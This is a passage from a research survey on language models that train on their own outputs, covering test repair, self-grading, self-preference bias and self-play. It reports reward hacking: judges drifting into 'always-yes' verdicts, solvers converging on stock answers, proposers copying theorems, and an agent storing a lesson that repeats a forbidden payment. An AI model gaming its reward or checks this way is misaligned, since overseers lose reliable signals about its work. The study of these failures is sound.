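4. Ask a strong model for wrong programs that pass, and compare their behaviour with the reference on several inputs. Rajan's first attack cost $1.43 for 50 tasks, and all the attacks and comparisons on SWE-bench together cost $14.36. Repeating the attack finds more: three runs with the stronger attacker exposed 35 of 49 tasks, compared with 28 or 29 in any single run.
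5. Repair a weak suite by adding tests that the reference passes and the wrong program fails, and confirm both by running them. Rajan's later pipeline produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. For a wrong test, the simplest repair is often to add the missing requirement to the task description.
6. Keep some tasks out of training and score the model on them with the strictest tests available. Training reward comes from the suite under suspicion, so it can't show whether the repairs helped.

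If no reference solution exists, a person can work out the expected outputs for a random sample of tests. Checking one test from each of 100 tasks is better than checking many tests from a few tasks, because tests for the same task can share a misreading of it. If all 100 are right, the true error rate of the tests is probably below 3%. If ten are wrong, it is probably between about 6% and 17%.

Human review takes much more time than these automated checks, and it still misses errors. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired benchmark, one model read every task for mismatches between instructions and tests. Four agent setups then attempted all 731 tasks and exposed 39 suspect tasks that the reading had missed, bringing the total to 200. According to Rajan, engineers repaired or retired 480 tasks in 404 hours, about 50 minutes each. When Rajan tried to get wrong programs past the tests for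 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, the tests for 23 of them still accepted one.

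## Letting a model grade its own open-ended writing

Majority voting and testing usually don't work for essays, advice and translations, because a program can't match the answers or run them. Two good letters of condolence may not share a sentence, so a majority vote can't select either, and advice to take a job may prove right or wrong only years later. The usual self-rewarding loop for this kind of writing therefore has the model grade its own output.

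### How a model learns from its own marks

Yuan and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 2024, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated it with Llama 3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with good answers and on 1,871 examples of grading. Each round then had four steps:

1. The model writes seven answers to each of about 5,000 new prompts.
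2. The same model gives every answer a mark out of five, with a short justification.
3. For each prompt, a program pairs the answer that has the highest mark with the one that has the lowest.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of training on pairs, makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The updated model does both the writing and the marking in the next round.

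Under the grading prompt, an answer can earn up to five points, one for each of these qualities: being relevant, covering much of the question, being useful, being well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and being expertly tailored to the user. No point explicitly requires the answer to be true. A judge may count accuracy as part of usefulness or expertise, but a confident answer with the wrong tax deadline could still earn full marks from a model that makes the same mistake.

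Earlier experiments usually ran two or three rounds, but Wang and colleagues ran four. The win rate in the table is the share of AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts (general requests) on which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Preview's. The length-controlled version adjusts for AI judges' tendency to prefer long answers.

| Self-graded rounds | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length | GSM8K accuracy |
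|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 8.7% | 1,324 | 53.0% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 13.3% | 1,567 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 17.0% | 1,789 | 54.6% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 17.5% | 1,865 | 54.9% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 19.9% | 1,882 | 55.0% |

### What an AI judge's win rate can show

The opponent in this test is long out of date, so the scores are less useful now than the change between rounds. The win rate more than tripled while the answers grew 42% longer. The extra length can't explain the whole gain, because the length-controlled rate more than doubled. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the score rose from 6.3 to 8.8 while the answers became slightly shorter.

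The model evidently learned to write answers that GPT-4o prefers. It is harder to tell whether those answers were better, because GPT-4o had also helped choose the grading examples. Wang and colleagues kept only the examples on which GPT-4o's ranking matched the existing one. The model therefore learned to grade somewhat like GPT-4o, trained on its own grades, and then received its final score from GPT-4o. Better writing and a closer match to GPT-4o's preferences would both raise that score.

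Scores on tests with fixed answers rose much less. Accuracy increased by 2.0 points on the math test GSM8K and by 1.3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A win rate can therefore triple with little improvement in accuracy. These small gains don't show that the model's writing failed to improve, because the loop did not specifically train it on mathematics or misconceptions.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the model's own grades with those of Auto-J, a separate grading model. Training with the 13-billion-parameter version of Auto-J made the model clearly better at writing than self-grading did, while the 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-grading.

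### Good and bad answers grow alike

DPO learns from the difference between two answers. Let $g_w$ be the change in the weights that would make the chosen answer more likely, and $g_l$ the change that would do the same for the rejected one. The update is proportional to

$$(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,(g_w - g_l)$$

The first factor lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. If the two answers are nearly the same, $g_w$ and $g_l$ almost cancel, so the model learns almost nothing, however good the judge is.

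Wang and colleagues found that the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as marked by GPT-4o-mini, shrank over the rounds to about a ninth of its initial size. One reason is that the newest model writes both answers, so its worst answer improves along with its best. Wang and colleagues call this a collapse of training, but the win rate in their run was still rising in the fourth round, so the signal had weakened but training had not yet collapsed.

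Their remedy takes the rejected answer from the starting model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. They also train a temporary next version of the model and use its best answer if it scores higher. Two such rounds, which need about as much computing as four ordinary ones, raised the win rate to 29.4%. Using the starting model's answers alone reached 29.1% after four rounds, so most of the benefit came from the contrast with the starting model. The answers averaged 2,063 in length, longer than under the ordinary method.

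Training on pairs seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on its highest-scoring answers, the win rate peaked at 7.3% after two rounds and fell to 5.6% after four, slightly below where it started.

### The judge comes to accept everything

A model that writes and judges with the same weights can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. Suppose a user asks for a letter of under 200 words that thanks the reader and contains no exclamation marks. The model's letter meets the first two requirements but contains one exclamation mark, so it earns a reward of 2/3. The reward rises to 1 whether the model learns to leave out the exclamation mark or learns to answer "yes" when asked if the letter has none.

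Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call the result "always-yes collapse" in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts with requirements of this kind. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, and Command R7B judged its own answers against every item. Its score on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

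A judge that accepts everything gives every answer the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. Most of the damage therefore probably happens earlier, while the judge still rejects some answers but approves more and more wrong ones.

Other runs separate the effect of a changing judge from that of a weak one. When Dash and colleagues used the untrained model as a judge and kept its weights fixed, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, so freezing the judge prevented the decline but brought no gain. With the same checklists, a separate judge with 20 billion parameters raised the score to 82.4%, and one with 120 billion raised it to 84.0%.

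Dash and colleagues then stabilised the shared model in three ways. They trained it to judge examples with known labels, added its own recent answers to that training when its repeated verdicts on them largely agreed, and penalised "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed overall. With eight verdicts per item, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The known labels are an outside check on the judge, so the loop is no longer closed. The stabilised runs were a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the remedy would last.

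Breaking a request into a checklist makes judging easier. For the 20-billion-parameter judge, $J$ (one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates) rose from 0.14 when it gave one verdict on a whole answer to 0.59 when it judged single requirements. The method suits instructions that divide into separate requirements, but an essay can meet every item on a list and still be dull or badly argued.

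### The judge's tastes become the writer's

A model that overrates all its own answers equally does no harm in a loop that pairs those answers with each other. If the judge adds one point to everything the model writes, the highest and lowest marks still go to the same answers. Uniform leniency matters when the loop keeps every answer above a fixed mark, or compares the model's answers with someone else's.

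A judge's preferences do harm when they favour some of the model's answers over others. Suppose the judge gives an extra half-point to answers with bullet points. That half-point will decide many close comparisons. Because the resulting errors all favour bullet points, they don't cancel out across a batch as random errors do, and the next model will write more bullet points.

Studies of self-preference bias mostly compare how a model judges its own answers with how it judges other models' answers. They show how closely a model's grading preferences match the way it writes, but they don't directly measure the effect of this bias inside a self-improvement loop.

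*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers with their authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, at about 3.4 instead of 4.7. All eight models favoured their own answers. The difference was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

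This bias seems to arise because a model writes the kind of answer it also rates highly. Random judging would not produce it, because a judge that ranked at random would tend to place a weak answer of its own too high and a strong one too low, and those errors would average out to zero across the eight models. Recognising a name can't explain it either, since the bias weakened slightly when Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each answer. But they compared the models with each other, not with clinicians, so the results don't show whose taste was better.

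### How much of the bias is real

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook confusion for a model's bias toward its own answers. Those studies counted how often a judge preferred its own answer when another model's was better. But a model that answers a question badly may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them.

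One test of self-preference replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% probability of being better, compared with 32.7% for other models' inferior answers, so only 4.9 points depended on authorship. Across 37,448 comparisons from several studies, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap, even though neither answer was the judge's own.

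The remaining 10.4% is unevenly spread. Qwen2.5-32B looked less biased than the smaller model because it gave its own inferior answers 22.3%. But it gave other models' inferior answers only 10.4%, so its true self-preference was 11.9 points, larger than the smaller model's. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that greater ability often did not bring less bias among 20 models. The study compared answers that two other models had marked as equally good. Having the judge compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

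More exact grading criteria reduce the bias but don't remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether answers met specific requirements that a program could also check. For each judge, they divided how often it wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

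On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, where the judges predicted whether programs would pass tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. The problem is smaller than that ratio suggests, because the ratio compares small error rates and GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts. Difficulty explained only part of the ratio, which was still about 14 among the programs that all the judges found hardest to assess.

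The same study covers open-ended medical conversations, which judges score using criteria written by people. GPT-5 scored itself between four and five points out of 100 higher than the majority verdict of five large models, and the smallest Gemma model scored itself nearly 11 points higher. The two Llama models showed no such bias. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy, which suggests that a self-grading loop would distort style sooner than facts.

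These findings are compatible, because much of the older evidence for self-preference came from judges that could not tell good answers from bad, while a smaller preference survives better controls. The difference between confusion and bias matters less in a training loop than in a ranking of models, since both make the judge choose the wrong answer in a pair. However, confusion mostly weakens the training signal, while a consistent bias pushes the model toward whatever the judge prefers.

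### Do a model's habits build up?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that a slight habit rarely grows into a strong one when each generation of a model learns from the last through ordinary fine-tuning. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.

In one study, researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's text. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait out of 100. A run counted as amplification if the score was at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth cycle or later. This happened in 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents. In most runs, the trait stayed level or faded.

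When a trait did grow, small changes to the setup could stop the growth. One model became more superstitiously optimistic when its trait came from 24 examples, but the trait almost disappeared with 26. In ten repeats of one such run with different random seeds, the trait never grew again, though flattery grew in five of its ten repeats. Strong growth also tended to ruin the writing, and the superstitious model ended up producing strings of lucky emojis.

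With DPO, by contrast, traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings. Roe and colleagues always used the newest model's answers as the chosen ones and the initial model's as the rejected ones, and they continued training the same weights from cycle to cycle. The text stayed mostly coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. When they restarted each cycle from the initial model instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

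These results weaken the argument that any bias in a loop must grow. Copying a habit tends to preserve or dilute it, but repeatedly training a model to differ from its starting point strengthens the habit each time. The experiments didn't use a judge to pick the pairs, so they don't test what a judge's preferences would add.

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose for vanishing differences between chosen and rejected answers keeps the training signal strong, but it may also amplify traits because it resembles the setup that amplified them. It too continues training from the newest weights, often with a new answer as the chosen one and an old answer as the rejected one. Restarting from the initial model might prevent the amplification, but these experiments don't show that the gains in win rate would remain.

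### What the theoretical guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical argument that repeated self-rewarding is stable. The reward in their theory is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, not a mark out of five. They ask how often the model still fails to concentrate on its favourite answer after $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which that answer has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

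$$\frac{A+B}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad A=\sqrt{1/c}, \qquad B=\sqrt{\kappa_0\,r^{\,T-1}}, \qquad r=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

The number of samples per round is $n$, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. The lowest probability that any model in the run gives its most likely answer to any prompt is $c$. The average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely answer is $\kappa_0$. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the ideal result of an update.

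Fu and colleagues emphasise $B$, which shrinks exponentially with more rounds, and conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model. But $c$ covers the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$ and $B$ can't exceed $A$. By this formula, adding rounds after the first can at most halve the guaranteed error.

The assumption about $c$ is also hard to meet in open-ended writing. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 1.4 billion. The bound would then guarantee nothing until a round had more than a billion samples.

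Like the earlier results on sharpening, the guarantee covers the model's confidence, not the quality of its writing. A model that becomes confident in a bad essay satisfies it as well as one that becomes confident in a good one.

### Voting on meaning

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the judge by adapting the majority vote to free text. The model writes 64 answers to a prompt. A small, separate embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program removes outliers by keeping only the largest cluster of similar answers, then scores each remaining answer by its average similarity to the others. The most similar answer becomes the chosen half of a DPO pair, and the least similar becomes the rejected half.

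The table gives German-to-English translation scores before and after training. BLEU measures how much of the wording matches a reference translation.

| Model | Before | Self-judging | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.12 | 3.45 | 18.04 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.64 | 18.62 | 20.44 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16.42 | 18.34 | 20.19 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 2.91 | 2.06 | 5.28 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 6.35 | 4.78 | 8.71 |
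| Llama, 8 billion | 20.22 | 20.83 | 20.76 |

Self-judging helped three models and harmed the other three, and a model that improved on one task could get much worse on another. The largest Llama model improved slightly on German, but its score fell from 24.32 to 11.46 on French and from 20.68 to 0.08 on summarising news. Semantic voting caused no large decline on any task, though some of its gains were tiny, and rewarding confidence worked better than semantic voting for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on most tasks. Semantic voting also took at most a few per cent of the time that self-judging needed to choose the pairs.

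The embedding model is separate from the model in training, but it measures similarity, not correctness, so semantic voting still rewards agreement. The paper gives the example of the German phrase "im Boden versinken", which describes wanting to vanish from embarrassment. The sampled translations include "sink to the ground" and "sink into the ground". Voting can eliminate a version that leaves the phrase in German, but if most samples translate it too literally, a literal translation wins.

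The method also favours the typical answer, which suits translation and summaries better than fiction or advice. If 60 of 64 stories have the same twist, the method will probably discard the most original one as an outlier or use it as the rejected example in a preference pair.

### What human raters have found

Most of these multi-round results depend on automatic scores. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the writing, and Roe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. The decline that Dash and colleagues found is better supported because a program checked the answers, but it concerns instructions with definite requirements rather than open-ended writing.

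In the translation experiment by Xu and colleagues, which tested revision without training, human ratings did not measurably improve over many rounds, even though GPT-4's marks rose. A training loop could behave better or worse, but its rising marks deserve the same suspicion.

People and AI judges also disagree often enough to hide a small gain. Yang and colleagues chose answers of similar quality to the same question and had three experts group those they considered equally good. The experts and the AI judges agreed on whether two answers were equally good in 79.8% of cases. Raters could measure the effect of several rounds of training directly by comparing answers from the first and last models without knowing which model wrote which. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error on the share preferring the later model would be about five percentage points, which is small enough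 to confirm a large improvement but not the gain from a single late round.

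## Letting a model set its own problems

In proposer-solver self-play, a model both writes and solves its training problems. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and reinforcement learning trains both. Often a single model fills both roles, with a different prompt for each.

Letting a model set its own problems gives it an endless supply of problems that can get harder as it improves. This also adds a new source of error, because the model can write a problem with no right answer, such as finding the area of a triangle from only two of its sides.

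### Rewarding problems of middling difficulty

A solver learns little from a problem that it always or never gets right, so designers reward the proposer for problems in between. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) base this reward on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that are correct:

$$r = 1 - s \quad \text{if } 0 < s < 1, \qquad r = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, base it on $p$, the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer:

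$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The Absolute Zero formula gives a reward of 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one it gets right half the time. The R-Zero formula gives its highest reward, 1, when half the answers agree. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for questions whose wording resembles others in the batch.

More importantly, $s$ measures correctness, while $p$ measures only agreement. A hard problem and a badly posed one can both split the solver's answers evenly, and the R-Zero formula then gives both the same reward.

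### Absolute Zero: a program run supplies the answer

In Absolute Zero, the model acts as proposer by writing a short Python program and an input. Python runs the program to get the output, so the model can't supply a wrong answer key. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples, and Python checks the result. Python also screens most proposed programs, rejecting any that crash, load certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

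Training started from one program that returns its input unchanged. The 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 improved its average on code benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had trained only on code. The mean of the two averages rose by 10.2 points, compared with 5.7 for a 3-billion-parameter model, 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model and 3.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

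Most of the gain came from practice on checked problems, and learning to set problems added little. The general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 39.8% to 46.8% when Zhao and colleagues trained it both to set and to solve problems, and to 45.4% when they trained it only to solve them.

### R-Zero: the solver's vote supplies the answer

R-Zero sets mathematics questions in words, so Python can't run them. It trains two copies of a base model in turns, one as a challenger and the other as a solver. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A question enters the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match that label.

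After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score had risen from 42.6% to 49.9% on seven mathematics tests, and from 26.3% to 31.2% on three tests of general reasoning. The size of the mathematics gain is uncertain. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the same model and tests and found a rise from 46.2% to 49.1%. Their score for the trained model is close to the original one, but their score for the untrained model is 3.6 points higher, a difference equal to about half of the original gain.

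The pseudo-labels got worse as training went on. Huang and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions from each round and found that 79% were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. With Gemini's answers as the reference, accuracy was lower and fell faster. The table gives those figures for the usual two-model version and for a version in which one model played both roles.

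| Round | Two models: labels right | Two models: mathematics score | One model: labels right | One model: mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |

The labels got worse partly because the questions got harder. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the first-round solver got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. The version in which one model both wrote and answered the questions did worse throughout, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Shared weights caused a similar problem when a model judged its own writing.

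Wrong labels can't be the whole reason that scores eventually fell. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were right.

### Questions that have no answer

Li and colleagues checked the questions rather than the labels, using GPT-5.6-Sol to judge 200 questions from each round of R-Zero. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The others had missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions.

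R-Zero's agreement filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove badly posed questions because the solver's answers to them would rarely agree. The filter also drops questions on which the solver's answers nearly always agree, and many of those are probably easy and valid. An invalid question has no right answer, so by this count at most 28% of the fifth-round labels could have been right.

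Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions do harm by training the same base model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the other. The model scored 49.9% after training on the repaired set and 46.5% after training on the original, barely above its score before training.

The questions also became repetitive. In the fifth round, three problem types made up 59.5% of a sample of the training questions. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it missed most of this and split the largest type into 22 separate groups.

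R-Quest trains the solver to reject invalid questions and penalises the proposer for writing them. To discourage repetition, it uses a frozen copy of the base model to compare each new question with eight others from the batch. The proposer earns no difficulty reward if any of the eight is the same type of problem. A question whose type makes up a share $q$ of the batch passes with probability of about $(1-q)^8$, which is 43% when $q$ is 10% and 6% when $q$ is 30%.

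After ten rounds, R-Quest had raised the model's score to 51.9%, while R-Zero had lowered it to 34.6%. R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds when it ran without the validity check. Without the novelty check, the score declined more gently and stayed above its starting level.

The check worked even though it was far from accurate. On 297 test questions, the final solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones but, by the paper's figures, accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. Discarding good questions is acceptable when filtering training data because the proposer can always write more. However, R-Quest is not a closed loop, because GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the examples that first taught the solver to recognise invalid questions, and a tenth of the solver's later training repeated such examples.

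*Learning What to Practice* (2026) also considers the support for the second most common answer when filtering questions. If five of ten answers agree and four others agree on something else, another ten could easily produce a different label, whereas the label is much more stable if the other five all differ. R-Zero's filter treats these two cases alike, so the paper's method also requires the most common answer to have a clear lead over the second. That makes labels more consistent, but a question can still have a stable wrong answer.

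### Seven settings, with and without a data gate

Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ in both their rewards and their filters, so comparing them can't show which matters more. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both the proposer, which wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver, which predicted the printed output.

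They varied three parts of the loop:

- **Solver's reward.** The solver earned a reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other answers. Under the agreement reward, an answer that appeared $k$ times in 16 samples earned $k/16$.
- **Proposer's reward.** The proposer earned more when the solver failed more often. Failure meant missing either the program's real output or the output that the proposer had claimed.
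- **Data gate.** With the gate on, a problem entered the training pool only if its program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format could enter.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression in it gives exactly one whole number. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

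| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
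| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The models learned to predict Python output in every setting with the gate on, and rewarding agreement lowered their scores by only four points. Without the gate, their performance on Python collapsed in every setting, even when they were rewarded for matching the real output. They also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code.

The evidence from the small language is weaker. Its test had 150 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are much larger than that margin, but the gains with the gate on are close to it.

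### Why ungated loops collapsed

When the solver's reward depends on agreement among its answers, it gains the most from a stock answer on defective problems. Suppose a Python program prints a set of three words in an order that changes from run to run. If the solver's 16 answers are spread evenly over the six possible orders, each earns about 0.17 on average. If all 16 are "None", each earns 1. On a clear problem that the solver already gets right 14 times out of 16, each right answer earns 0.875, so the solver gains little by switching to a stock answer.

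Pu and colleagues found that once the solver's sampled answers agreed on the same wrong answers, it received higher rewards on defective problems than on sound ones. Within about 200 steps, its agreement reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0. The loop could not recover, because GRPO provides no learning signal when rewards are identical.

Solvers rewarded for the real output failed on Python for a different reason. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects, so the recorded output was partly arbitrary and the solver couldn't predict it. Such programs can't be written in the small language, which is why solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting scores there, while those rewarded for agreement still collapsed.

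More surprisingly, giving the proposer access to the real output sped up the collapse on Python when the solver's reward depended on agreement. The real output affected only which problems the proposer wrote and was never used to mark the solver's answers wrong. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver could reach agreement faster.

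This explanation is less well supported than the main result. It does not fit well with the finding that agreement is rewarded most on defective problems, and the experiment did not vary how clean the programs were while holding everything else fixed. In the small language, the loop whose proposer used the real output also finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

### What the gate does not show

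Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability whatever the reward. They tested three of the four possible reward combinations with the gate on, and all three were stable. But the gate works by running programs, so even the loop that rewarded only agreement had outside help. The gate established that a right answer existed, though it didn't tell the solver whether its own answer was right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a fully closed loop is stable. R-Zero is closer to a fully closed loop because its filter uses only the solver's own answers, and that filter let more and more invalid questions through.

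Running a program twice is also an imperfect test. A program that prints one of two results at random passes half the time, and one that picks from ten results passes a tenth of the time. More runs would catch more of these programs. Strictness matters because deliberately letting some failed programs through caused a collapse that was partly hidden in a broad average of test scores.

The gated loop eventually ran short of new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. In the loop that used real outputs throughout, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, slowed while it reused old problems, and then stopped improving. Loosening the gate did not help, so Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside problems from time to time.

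### What self-play adds to the base model

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models with the models they started from. The self-play models did better when each model had only a few tries at a question. With many tries, the starting models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly made existing solutions easier to find, without much loss of variety.

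Chae and colleagues also offer a proof that self-play can't go beyond the base model. If a solution has zero probability at the start, the model never samples it and so is never rewarded for it. In practice, this rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. A second version of the argument limits how much the probability of a very unlikely solution can grow in a single step, but this can still allow large changes over a long run. Growth of 10% per step would multiply a probability by almost 200 million in 200 steps.

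The proposer set harder problems as training went on, but the exact difficulty target seems to matter less than the checking. When Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate, like R-Zero's, its accuracy in validation tests fell by 2%. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated Absolute Zero's training three times and compared it with one run that trained only the solver. Training the proposer as well raised the coding average from 55.0% to 56.9% but left the mathematics average about the same, at 47.7% compared with 48.0% for the solver alone.

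Two equally difficult problems can also teach different things. CompassPlay therefore rewards a problem if training on its solution would change the model's weights in a similar direction to training on the solutions of 32 mathematics problems from an outside collection. This raised accuracy by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward.

### Checking with solvers and proof checkers

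More recent systems extend self-play to other tasks that a program can check. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes planning problems, such as how to divide work between machines at the lowest cost, and translates them into equations. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solves these for the best value. The same model must then reach that value from the description in words alone, writing its own equations and code.

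Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base with no curated training data, the system answered 90.3% of the questions in six benchmarks correctly. The best earlier system, trained on about 50,000 annotated examples, scored 90.4%. The earlier system did much better on the complex problems in one benchmark, scoring 77.5% compared with the new system's 58.6%. Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, as the overall score fell to 84.3% when the proposer was not trained. Jiang and colleagues rewarded the proposer for validity and for features such as constraints that share variables.

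Gurobi checks the equations but not whether they match the problem description. If the description asks for at least ten loaves and the equations allow at most ten, Gurobi will solve the wrong problem, and a model that follows the description correctly will lose its reward. The system discards problems that the model never gets right, which should remove many such mismatches. But if the model sometimes makes the same mistake when writing a problem and when solving it, the problem stays in the pool and training rewards the mistake.

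*Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks in software environments. The proposer explores the environment and then describes a task, and the solver earns a reward for reaching the same final state or completing parts of the task. A rule-based gate rejects descriptions that mention any application or object that doesn't appear in the proposer's own run, but a description can pass and still leave out a step that the final state depends on.

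A valid problem can also be worthless for training. In a second experiment, CompassPlay's proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a related one. Lean checked the solver's proofs. The proposer received a higher reward if learning the new proof would change the weights in a similar direction to learning the old one. The easiest way to do this was to copy the theorem, often by renaming parts of it. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies, and Lean had accepted proofs of all of them.

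When the system was rewarded for difficulty instead, copying fell below 1% by iteration 40. Multiplying CompassPlay's reward by a measure of how much the wording had changed also suppressed copying. With this change, CompassPlay proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems as the system rewarded for difficulty, using 40% less computing time, though each result comes from a single run.

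## Letting an agent store its own lessons

An agent that keeps notes can carry a mistake into later tasks without any change to its weights. Its notes may be reflections (comments on why an attempt failed), episodes (records of a task and what the agent did) or skills (reusable instructions or code). Before a new task, a program finds the most relevant notes, usually by comparing task descriptions, and adds them to the prompt.

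*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent changing a reservation under rules that forbid paying for changes with travel certificates. The agent tries a certificate anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, so it stores advice to reorder them and retry. The rejection was accurate feedback, but the stored lesson still recommends the forbidden payment. The paper calls this a self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes a mistake during a task and then endorses it in a stored lesson.

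### How closely agents follow old episodes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about medical records by writing code, one planned a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with it. The paper plots this relationship as curves but gives no single figure for its strength.

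Copying an old output helps if it was right. Xiong and colleagues started each agent with a small set of reference episodes and compared four rules for adding new ones. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed successfully.

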